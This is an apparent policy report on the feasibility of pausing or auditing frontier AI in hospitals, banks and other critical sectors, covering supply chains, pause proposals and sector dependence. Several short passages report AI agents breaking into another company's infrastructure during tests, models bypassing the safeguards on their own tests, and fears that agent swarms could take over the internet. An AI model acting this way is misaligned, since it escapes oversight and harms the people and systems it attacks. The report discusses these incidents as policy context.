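# A Short Pause or Audit Period for Frontier AI in Critical Sectors: Is It Feasible Before Dependence Sets In?

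## What would a narrow pause stop, and what would it leave running?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model can write software, summarise a contract or turn a conversation with a patient into a medical record. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their models to other companies, which build products on them. Some people worry that hospitals and banks are adopting these products faster than anyone can check them. They want a narrow pause, which would halt deployment for a limited time, at least in critical sectors, while independent auditors examine the systems. Deployment means making a model available for use, as distinct from training it. Critical sectors are those, such as health, finance, energy and defence, whose interruption quickly endangers life, safety or the economy.

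How much a pause would disrupt depends mostly on what it stops. A hospital keeps everything it has today if a developer holds back a model that nobody uses yet, but it may lose a good deal if somebody switches off the model that drafts its doctors' notes.

### How a model reaches a hospital or a bank

Those notes are a useful example because AI scribes are common and their task is easy to picture. A scribe records the conversation between clinician and patient and drafts the note that the clinician would otherwise type. The clinician then reviews the draft. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026), a study from Emory University, counted 2,784 US hospitals that used record-keeping software from Epic, the country's largest vendor of it, in June 2025. Of those hospitals, 62.6% belonged to health systems that had adopted a scribe or were installing one.

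Epic released its own AI scribe, AI Charting, in February 2026, and Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live* gives enough detail to trace the chain behind it. A developer trains a model. A cloud provider, in this case Microsoft Azure, runs the model on its servers and answers requests over the network. Epic, the software vendor, writes the product that captures the visit, passes the material to a model and puts the draft note into the patient's record. The hospital, as the operator, buys the product and decides which clinicians get it. The whole chain serves one task, writing the note. The hospital typically has no copy of the model, so a company further up the chain can cut off its access.

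Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, chart links of this kind among about 9,700 organisations. They call one organisation upstream of another if it supplies inputs the other needs for its AI work, and they note that an upstream company's actions affect everyone below it, down to the end user. A ban that binds developers has to reach only a few companies, but it affects every product built on their models, including many that raised no concerns. A ban that binds hospitals instead is better targeted, but it has to reach thousands of them.

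A hospital can be both vendor and operator. Singapore General Hospital built its own AI scribe, Note Buddy, on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*. Epic uses "a variety of different models", its spokesperson told Fierce Healthcare. If a rule covered only frontier models, a hospital would have to ask its vendor which model wrote each note before it knew whether the rule applied. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, where people upload their own medical records, and a ban addressed to hospitals would not cover it.

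Banks depend on similar chains of suppliers, and a bank may have no contract with the developer whose model it relies on. Global News reported that in a survey of the financial sector between October 2025 and January 2026, 69% of all respondents and 76% of those from industry relied on OpenAI, while just over half used Google's models. Participants in a workshop held by OSFI, Canada's banking regulator, worried in particular about "nth party" dependencies, a bank's reliance on its suppliers' suppliers.

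### Training, internal use and release

Developers train a model and put it to work well before any hospital can buy it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, while a cluster of only a few can run the finished model. The developer then deploys the model internally, which Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define as making a system available only inside the organisation that developed it. Employees often use it with fewer safeguards than customers will get, and may give it access to company code and training systems that no customer can reach.

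This stage can last weeks or months. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before release, and that Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model in internal use from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it. The stages also overlap. The paper's definition of internal use includes a company running a model already on sale with weaker filters or wider access for its own staff.

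A narrow pause would stop only the last stage, public deployment, and leave training and internal deployment running. Kwon and Casper find that regulatory obligations also apply mainly at external release, although laws in California and New York address internal use. A developer whose new model is on hold for three months could therefore spend those months using it, including to build the next one. This is plausible because developers increasingly use their most capable models to automate AI research, as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

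### Three forms of narrow pause, and a different kind

A narrow pause can take three forms. A pause on training, the older and better-known idea, stops something else again.

| Pause | What stops | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Hold on new releases | Developers put no new frontier model on the market | All models and uses already in place; training; internal deployment |
| Freeze on new uses | Organisations in a sector extend AI to no further tasks | Their present uses; new releases for everyone else |
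| Withdrawal | People lose a model they already use | Training; other models, unless the ban covers them too |
| Pause on training | Developers train nothing above a set level | Sale and use of finished models |

A hold on new releases would leave a hospital's current AI scribe running, but the hospital would go without the better model it would otherwise have received. A scribe interprets as well as transcribes, so it can omit details, attribute a remark to the wrong person or fabricate content, as the review *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* warns. If the next model makes fewer such errors, a hold keeps the worse one in the clinic for longer. Vendors also adjust these products constantly, so a hold would need a rule for distinguishing a new model from a retuned old one.

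Developers sometimes hold back a model voluntarily. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small set of cybersecurity partners and did not plan to sell it generally, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. This restriction did not require any hospital to give up a tool it already used.

Under a freeze on new uses, a hospital could keep the AI functions it already used but could not add others. AI Charting, for example, drafts notes and also queues up medical orders based on the conversation. A hospital that used only the notes when the freeze began could not switch on the orders, while a neighbouring hospital that had switched them on a week earlier could keep them. A freeze would therefore favour early adopters, and advance notice of one would probably lead hospitals to rush to switch on new functions before it began.

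A freeze on new tasks also does little to limit the volume of existing ones. One large academic health system offered an AI scribe to more than 2,400 clinicians on 15 January 2025, and by 31 March the tool had contributed to 20.1% of visit notes, according to Vanderbilt University's *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026). A freeze starting on 16 January would have allowed all of that growth, because the scribe was already being used to write notes. To limit dependence, a freeze would also have to cap the number of users.

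If a regulator withdrew AI scribes, clinicians would have to type their notes again. The extra work this would create is partly known. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* summarises a study by Rotenstein and colleagues of 8,581 clinicians at five US academic institutions, which associated using a scribe with 16 fewer minutes of documentation per eight scheduled hours. Losing that time would be a nuisance, but probably bearable for most clinics. Much also depends on whether the regulator withdraws the use or only the model. If one model disappeared, Epic might be able to route its requests to another. Singapore General Hospital, however, built Note Buddy around GPT-4o's ability to handle conversations in mixed languages, and would presumably have to test any replacement from scratch.

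The best-known proposal was to pause training. On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called on all AI laboratories, in its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety protocols. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that it was not asking anyone to stop using systems already on the market, and suggested that the total computation in a training run could serve as the threshold.

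The laboratories did not pause and, if anything, sped up, as Aguirre (2024) conceded on the institute's behalf a year later in *The Pause Letter*. Governments did become more active that year, with a US executive order on sharing safety test results, a first global summit on AI safety and the European Union's AI Act.

The institute's proposed pause would have barely affected a hospital, which would have kept running its existing tools and could have found new tasks for them every week. The letter also set a minimum length but no condition for ending the pause, and the institute acknowledged that the governance measures it hoped for would take longer than six months. Short training pauses have happened since, for narrower reasons. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 after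 its models broke into another company's infrastructure during an internal test, and that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own.

### What "feasible" means

Almost any pause is possible if nobody minds what it costs or whether it achieves anything. A feasible one has to pass four tests.

1. Someone has the power to order it. A hospital can switch off its own scribe and a developer can hold back its own model, so the test is really about cases where they would rather not. Power over one link in the chain may also be useless at another: a health regulator that can instruct hospitals may have no say over what a developer releases.

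2. The disruption is bearable. What counts here is dependence, meaning how much people would lose if the system went away, after they had used whatever substitutes and fallbacks they have. A fallback is another way of doing the task that somebody keeps ready: people, older software or a different model. A scribe with heavy use can still involve little dependence, provided that clinicians have the time to type.

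3. An audit can learn something, in the time available, that changes the decision. An audit is an independent check of a developer's model, safeguards and practices against stated claims or standards. Auditors might test, for instance, how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past them. Whether the scribe invents symptoms in one hospital's cardiology clinic is a matter for validation, a check that a system works safely for one particular use, and a flawless audit of the underlying model would not settle it. If regulators would let the model back whatever the auditors found, the pause buys only delay.

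4. The pause holds, and it ends by a rule. It fails to hold if clinicians turn to chatbots on their own phones, or if vendors switch to an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, so that nobody can recall it. A restart rule is the condition, fixed beforehand, under which the pause ends. Without one, a pause can lapse on a date with nothing learned, or drag on because no official wants to sign the release.

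The three forms can perform very differently on these tests. A hold on new releases seems to cause little disruption, but it requires power over developers. A hospital can withdraw an AI scribe on its own authority, but it then has to deal with the consequences.

A pause may be more disruptive the later it comes. While a scribe is new, clinicians still remember how they managed without it and their schedules still allow time for typing; after some years, a hospital may have filled that time with patients. Barnett, who writes about restraining AI development as a whole, rates society's dependence on AI as "difficult" to reverse, and would ideally let existing systems keep running under any restraint to limit its burden. He also argues that there are no clear points of no return, so waiting for a signal is risky. It is harder to tell when dependence in a hospital or a bank becomes that difficult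 to reverse, and early enthusiasm is a poor guide. In the health system that launched its scribe in January 2025, 90.9% of the clinicians who answered a survey would have been disappointed to lose the tool, but only 22.1% of those asked had answered, and clinicians can be disappointed to lose a tool without depending on it. The speed of uptake is easier to measure. Clinicians' use of Epic's Insights feature, which summarises patients' medical information, nearly tripled between November 2025 and February 2026, to more than 16 million times a month. At that pace, a 90-day review that set no limit on use would end with almost three times as much use to unwind.

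## Who has proposed a time-limited halt or review, and on what terms?

None of the main proposals of 2026 would set up a 90-day review of AI in hospitals or banks. Campaigners for a halt generally want to stop frontier AI as a whole, with no date for restarting. Policy groups in Washington want each new model to pass a check before release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects a pause but wants the whole industry to slow down, and his terms are more detailed than those of most people who want a halt.

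### Moratoriums with no end date

The broadest demand came on 29 September 2026, when civil society groups called for an immediate global moratorium on developing, deploying and selling frontier AI. More than 60 organisations and experts backed it, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. In the statement, reprinted in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026), the signatories also ask investors to pause their financing. They define frontier AI by its potential to cause severe or widespread harm, but don't specify exactly which models count.

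The moratorium would last until governments and companies had met five conditions. Independent assessors would have to check models against internationally agreed safety and human rights standards before release. Companies would have to disclose their safety spending, serious incidents and failed tests. They would also have to prevent harm to human rights and the environment, with civil and criminal liability for the companies and their executives. Governments would have to prohibit capabilities that nobody can reliably control. The fifth condition is strict controls on AI in critical sectors, including health and finance.

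This is a condition of sorts for restarting, which the 2023 open letter lacked, but nobody could meet it soon. The signatories want governments to begin negotiating a binding international agreement, and that alone would probably take years. They also make no exception for models already on sale, so their demand, taken literally, would mean shutting down even the model behind a hospital's AI scribe.

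Krueger (2026), an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, calls for an "immediate, indefinite, and international moratorium" on AI development in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*. To enforce it, factories would stop making chips that can train models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can only run approved models. Krueger says this addresses the worry that rivals would carry on in secret, because they would have to hide a large stock of existing chips or manufacture new ones unseen. He and his co-authors estimate that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of the existing stock.

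A hospital could keep its AI scribe under this plan if the underlying model was on the approved list. Whoever kept the list would gain considerable power over hospitals and banks, because removing a model could disable it wherever it ran on these chips. However, Krueger proposes the chips to stop AI from advancing, not to allow time for product audits.

Two other campaigns target AI that does not exist yet and would not affect a bank's current software. More than 1,000 experts and public figures want a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that could outthink people at nearly every mental task. They would lift it only with broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. During the UN General Assembly in September 2026, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urged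 limits on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI.

### Requests for a way to slow down

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that had 1,171 signatures by the end of that month. Its signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They argue that society may need the option to buy time, and that competition discourages any single company or country from slowing down alone. They asked for less than ARY News' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026) reported, which described the statement as a call to slow the release of the most advanced models.

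The statement therefore does not propose a halt, specify a length or name an auditor. It still matters for feasibility, because people who would have to carry out a slowdown have said publicly that the tools for a coordinated one do not exist. However, they were referring to the pace of research across the whole industry, and a single company needs no new tools to keep a finished model off the market.

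Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not sign, but said the industry might have to pace itself while society adapts. He wanted to avoid anything that felt like collusion or regulatory capture, in which companies bend regulation to their own advantage. OpenAI went further in September, when Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, set out the company's support for mandatory national safety requirements and shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Lehane proposed no fixed pause and would apply the rules only to the handful of laboratories at the frontier.

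Governments have made similar requests. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) cites recent cases of AI systems bypassing the safeguards on their own tests. Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission joined this call for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

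### A check before each release

The American think tank Third Way wants something closer to a model-by-model hold on new releases. In the think tank's memo *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) proposes that every new frontier model undergo an independent evaluation, and that developers may not release a model that fails. He says decisions to block a model should be time-bound and, as far as possible, reversible, but he gives no number of days. He also says the aim is not to slow AI development.

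Sexton suggests two candidates to run a mandatory review and acknowledges faults in both. One is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that already tests frontier models when developers volunteer them. Government agencies can take years to decide, while developers release new models every few months. A government reviewer would also be open to interference from the White House. The other candidate is a licensed private auditor, which might be harder to politicise but would have more trouble obtaining classified information. Because developers would pay the auditor, it could end up approving whatever they submit. Under either arrangement, Sexton wants CAISI to receive at least $100 million a year, up from $15 million now. At the present budget, mandatory review could easily cause an unplanned pause, because finished models would have to wait for examiners.

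Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has drafted a fuller system in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. It would cover developers that spend at least $100 million a year on training and have begun or finished training a model that takes at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a level only the largest training runs reach. The government would set minimum safety standards, and its own examiners would check each developer against them. Accredited private auditors could take over some of these checks later.

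ARI would also let named senior officials issue emergency orders to halt a model's development, internal deployment or release, or to recall a model already in service. An order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did so, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case, but would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to uphold the order.

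The 72-hour limit restricts how long officials can act without going to court, and auditors could learn little in that time. The limit protects developers from a prolonged order but does less for a hospital, which could lose its AI scribe as soon as officials recalled the model. ARI proposes no notice period or fallback for customers. Under a slower mechanism in its blueprint, developers would have to write the conditions for stopping into their own safety plans, and would halt further development or deployment while a dispute over a safeguard remained unresolved.

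### Amodei's case for slowing without stopping

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed rules modelled on those of the US Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified third parties would test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of any model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei would limit this power to those four risks and add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

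By September he wanted to slow development as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors. The other reason was the summer's break-in by OpenAI's models, whose target was Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

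1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators, outside experts with access like an employee's, a continuing view of its work. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law would otherwise get in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

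He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He judges any delay by what people would do with the extra time. He argues that they could have done little with it in 2023, because the models were too weak to show the behaviour that worries researchers now. Current models show it, and he thinks another year or two of work on alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended, could greatly reduce the risk.

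Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He writes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. His argument about authoritarian states is a strong objection to halting research only in democracies, but a much weaker one to making hospitals wait three months for a finished model, because the developer could keep working in the meantime.

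The same essay sets out five principles for legislation, summarised in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Developers would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally. Government or licensed testers would examine the model and could block internal training as well as release, which goes beyond the June proposal. The law would require embedded evaluators. A "speed limit" would make developers wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Capability thresholds would stop training or deployment where safety and security had not kept up.

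Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for the speed limit, while Anthropic has voluntarily adopted 14 days. The company has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters for detecting misuse improve. Amodei describes these measures as experiments. He evidently considers a conditional pause on releases feasible, at least for a company acting by choice.

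Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for slowing it, and doubts that the industry should police itself. Amodei's proposed laws partly address this concern by giving government blocking power, but his voluntary measures still let Anthropic decide when its filters are good enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that states should stay free to pass stricter laws and that companies should remain liable for harm, but considers even the safety practices that Anthropic holds up as a model "woefully inadequate".

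The table compares the proposals that would actually stop something.

| Proposal | What stops | For how long | Trigger | Who audits | Who can block | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media Rights Agenda and other signatories | Development, deployment, sale and financing | No set length | None; starts at once | Independent assessors | Governments | Five conditions |
| Krueger | AI development, through the supply of training chips | Indefinite | None; starts at once | Not specified | Governments, by international agreement | No fixed end |
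| Sexton | Release of a new model | Time-bound, no figure | Every frontier release; a failed review blocks it | CAISI or licensed private auditors | CAISI, or government acting on an auditor's findings | Model passes, or the block expires |
| ARI, emergency order | Development, internal use or release; recall possible | 72 hours, longer if the government goes to court | Present or imminent severe harm | Government examiners, later also private ones | Senior officials, then a court | Order lapses or court rules |
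| Amodei, June | Release of a model; reversal possible | No set length | Unacceptable risk in one of four areas | Government agency or authorised private testers | Government | Presumably when the model meets the standard |
| Amodei, November speed limit | Use of a new model to improve the next | 60 to 90 days | A significantly more capable model | Embedded evaluators could check compliance | The law itself | Time runs out |

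### The case against a halt or a mandatory check

Opponents of a halt mainly fear that a rival country would use the time to overtake. Amodei shares that fear but thinks there is room to slow down. Others oppose even that. The heads of several large technology companies welcomed Amodei's September plan within hours of its publication, but Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia dissented, according to Parekh, and Washington then called the plan a hoax.

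President Donald Trump's position has since become more complicated. In early November he said he did not mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Yet his administration had already blocked new models from Anthropic and OpenAI on national security grounds, and both companies complied until it reversed the orders, ARY News reported. ARI complains that the administration regularly blocks releases using criteria it has not specified. The administration seems to object more to rules on when it may stop a model than to stopping one.

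Another argument against early regulation is that regulators often know too little about a new technology to weigh its costs and benefits, so a law may impose pointless paperwork and miss the real danger. Amodei found this persuasive until recently, and in 2023 and 2024 he preferred to require companies to disclose their safety procedures and test results. He now thinks the dangers of the models are clear enough for binding rules, but he still applies a version of the argument to their uses. In fields such as medicine and energy, he worries more that regulators will hold up useful products than that they will miss important risks. Drug candidates typically spend seven to eight years in the regulatory process, and he expects AI to increase the number entering it. A pause confined to critical sectors would cause delays in the fields where he most wants to avoid them.

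### Which proposals concern critical sectors?

Few proposals name a sector, and none of those here sets a length of time for a civilian one. The September moratorium call comes closest because it includes a condition on health and finance. But that condition is for lifting a general ban, so the controls would matter most once frontier AI was back on sale. A separate campaign concerns military use. In June 2026, the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement; AI-accelerated warfare must stop* opposed using AI in the chain of decisions that leads to an attack. Its signatories object to the practice itself, so a review period would not resolve their objection.

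The BMJ Group's *Doctors and public health experts join calls for halt to AI R&D* describes an international group that wanted AI research stopped until governments had properly regulated the technology's development and use. The doctors directed their proposed moratorium at laboratories and did not ask hospitals to switch off any AI systems in the meantime.

Sexton would give new models to the defenders of critical infrastructure before anyone else. An electricity company's security team could then use a model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers had the same tool. To preserve that head start, a sector-wide pause in energy or banking would have to exempt security work, which means distinguishing models that defend the network from those that help run it.

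Most of the proposed checks would also miss the everyday failures that worry hospitals, such as an AI scribe inventing a symptom. Amodei's four risks and ARI's five, which add chemical, nuclear and similar threats and large-scale manipulation, concern catastrophes and threats to national security.

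## How dependent are critical sectors on frontier AI now?

Most critical sectors could still do their essential work without frontier AI, though more slowly and sometimes less well. In finance, where the evidence is best, nearly every firm uses AI but few let it decide anything important. Cyber-defence is probably the most dependent, because attackers would keep their models. Present dependence matters mainly if a pause withdraws tools already in use, since the other two forms of pause would leave them running.

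### Why use is not dependence

The US Census Bureau's regular business survey most recently found that 25.0% of establishments use AI, with the share above 60% among computing and publishing firms, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The overall share was 17% to 20% between December 2025 and early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In Gallup's survey of employees, as of August 2026, 16% used AI at work daily, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year.

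Surveys of firms and surveys of workers can give very different impressions of AI adoption. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts adoption in late 2025 at about 18% of firms but 41% of workers. One reason is that firm surveys count a bank with 50,000 staff as one firm, and large firms adopt AI more often. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that 18% of firms use AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment.

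These figures don't measure what people would lose without AI. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues came closer in *AI and Time at Work* (2026) by asking US workers how much time it saves them. Most workers (55%) did not use AI regularly. The 9% who said it saved them eight or more hours a week accounted for more than half of all hours saved. Withdrawing AI would barely affect most workers, but this 9% would lose at least one working day a week.

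Saved hours are an imperfect measure too, because an hour spent checking suspicious payments matters more than an hour spent on slides. To judge how dependent an organisation is, one would need to know:

- how much of its work runs through the model, and whether the model advises a person or acts by itself;
- whether another model could take over, and how much testing that would need;
- whether staff can still do the task, and have the time;
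- how many suppliers the sector has, since organisations that share one would all lose it together.

### Finance

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulate British finance, survey firms about AI every two years. In the October 2026 edition, 86% of 196 firms used AI, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, systems that can carry out a series of steps towards a goal. The same share used agents to support human decisions, 46% had agents that could act within predefined rules, and only 2% had agents that could start and complete actions with little human involvement.

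The most common agents help staff with office work and coding. No more than 9% of firms expected to use agents within a year to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* story, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). If these firms lost their agents tomorrow, they could presumably still trade and make payments. The 46% are harder to judge, because an agent that acts within rules might handle ten cases a day or ten thousand, and at ten thousand a bank may not have the staff to take over.

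Firms also rated how important each AI system was to them, and considered about 7% highly material. Outside suppliers provided 53% of those, up from 35% in 2024, as Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, so roughly 4% of all reported systems were both highly material and supplied from outside. Losing these systems would hurt firms most, but only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of third-party systems, against 77% for systems built in-house. A bank that knows little about how a system works will struggle to tell whether a replacement is as good.

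The sample is small and the firms reported on themselves. The survey also covers more than frontier AI. Generative AI, which produces text, code or images, made up 56% of the reported systems, and the rest would include older techniques that a pause on frontier models would not affect. British finance therefore probably depends less on frontier models than the headline figures suggest.

### Health care

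In the third quarter of 2025, 37% of health care workers used AI at least a few times a year, compared with 58% of finance workers, according to Gallup figures in HR Grapevine (2025).

Hospitals' best-documented uses of frontier models are AI scribes and record summaries such as Epic's Insights. Both are advisory, because clinicians review the draft notes and can still open the full record. A scribe that queues up medical orders comes closer to acting, although a clinician can still check the orders before they go through. Clinicians still know how to do this work themselves, but it is less certain that they would have time during a pause, particularly for summaries, since reading a long record can take far longer than typing a note.

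US health-privacy rules require hospitals to plan for emergencies that damage the systems holding patients' records, so many hospitals have procedures for working on paper. But these plans concern the record system, and a hospital can comply without planning for the loss of its AI scribe alone.

### Government, defence and energy

Public evidence of dependence in these sectors comes mostly from individual projects. British civil servants use a tool called Consult to sort responses to public consultations into themes, and officials could go back to reading every response themselves. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial chatbots to its roughly three million military, civilian and contract staff. It started with Google's Gemini and later added rival models, so staff would have an alternative if one supplier dropped out.

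Military targeting is more worrying. The Maven Smart System, from the software company Palantir, combines satellite images with other intelligence and flags possible targets, though officers at least formally decide whether to approve them. Analysts can search images without it, but much more slowly, and in combat that may be little better than having no fallback.

In energy, frontier AI seems to be further from the controls. PJM, which runs the largest US power grid, has worked with Google on tools to process new power plants' applications to connect. Staff at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California use AI to search technical documents. People can do both jobs by hand. Grid operators balance supply and demand with specialised software that is much older than chatbots, and North American reliability standards require them to have a plan for losing their main control centre. Losing a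 frontier model is unlikely to force them to use that plan.

### Software and cyber-defence

Programmers probably hand over more work to frontier models than any other profession. A coding agent can write a program, run it, read the error messages and try again. But it is comparatively easy to replace, because it produces ordinary code that another model or a programmer can take over. A software company that lost one model could switch to a rival's, possibly within days. If it lost all frontier models at once, it would keep its existing software, but its programmers would have to maintain it without the models' help, and some of them might never have read the code.

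Unlike in the other sectors, a pause would leave cyber-defence worse off than it was before it adopted AI, because attackers now have AI too and would not observe the pause. A hospital that returns to typing is about as well off as it was before it had a scribe, but a security team that returns to older scanning software and human analysts would face attackers who still use AI. In the British survey, 57% of respondents rated the risk of large-scale AI-related cyberattacks as high or severe, and 80% expected it to be so within one to three years. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) also cites the growing abilities of AI agents and open-weight models as a reason cyber risk is becoming a more prominent threat to financial stability. These risks strengthen the case for exempting defensive security work from any withdrawal.

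### Heavy use with a fallback: hurricane forecasting

The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025, and it ranks Google DeepMind's among its best tools, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). On average, DeepMind's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day ones. Michael Lowry reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) that, in the 2026 season through 6 September, the model predicted storms' paths better than the centre's official forecasts, by up to 30% five days ahead.

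The centre's forecasters still consult models that calculate the weather from the laws of physics, including the US Global Forecast System, the main European model and a US system built specifically for hurricanes. They compare these with one another and with averages of several models, and then a human specialist writes the official forecast. The physics-based systems would have to keep running even if forecasters stopped consulting them, because AI weather models typically start from an estimate of the current atmosphere that those systems help produce.

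If DeepMind's model disappeared, the centre would still issue forecasts, but it would lose roughly a day of warning at the same accuracy. The centre can measure that loss because it has other forecasts to compare. DeepMind's model is a specialised weather system, not a frontier model in the sense used here, but keeping an alternative in regular use would also suit a bank or hospital, because a fallback that staff use every day is much more dependable than one that exists only in a manual.

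### How many organisations share a supplier?

The three largest providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that British financial firms reported in 2026. In the 2024 survey, the top three made up 73% of reported cloud providers but only 44% of model providers, according to CMS's *BoE/FCA*. Models may well be more concentrated elsewhere, since most firms in the Canadian survey described earlier relied on OpenAI. Cloud concentration also extends beyond finance. The Next Web (2026) reported a UK Treasury finding that more than 65% of the country's organisations use the same four cloud companies.

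Cloud figures overstate what a pause would take away, because a bank that had to stop using a model would keep its servers, databases and payment systems. But Microsoft, Google and Amazon also sell access to frontier models through their clouds, so an order to any of them could affect a large part of a country's financial sector on the same day. Switching to a rival is also harder when many firms share a supplier. If a regulator withdrew OpenAI's models in Canada, most of the surveyed firms would need a replacement at the same time, and the remaining suppliers might not have the capacity.

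It is harder to tell how many hospitals rely on the same model, because a vendor such as Epic uses several. The hospitals' shared reliance on Epic itself is more obvious.

Wraight reports that 40% of respondents from British firms now see their reliance on critical outside suppliers as a high or severe concern, and 63% expect it to be one within one to three years.

### Do firms have to keep a fallback?

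The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to have an exit plan for any outside digital service that supports a critical or important function. The plan must identify alternatives and a way to move to them, and firms must test it. A model that a bank buys as an online service appears to fall under this duty if, for instance, it helps to screen payments, but not if it only tidies up emails. If the model is built into another company's product, the bank's plan will probably cover replacing the product but may leave out the model.

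DORA also lets EU regulators directly supervise the technology companies they consider critical to finance. In November 2025 they named 19, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025). OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the list.

The UK has a similar regime for critical third parties, suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The first four suppliers it covered, from 13 July 2026, were Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Regulators can demand information from them and set rules, but only for the systemic services they provide to finance, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. A frontier model that a bank rents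 through Microsoft's cloud would therefore be covered only if it counted as a systemic service.

The Treasury could designate an AI developer as a critical third party. The law sets no limit on the number of critical third parties, and A-Team Insight notes that the regime is technology neutral. The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* mentions work with industry on the risks of relying on a few model providers. But designating a developer would not in itself give any bank a fallback, because firms remain responsible for their own contingency plans.

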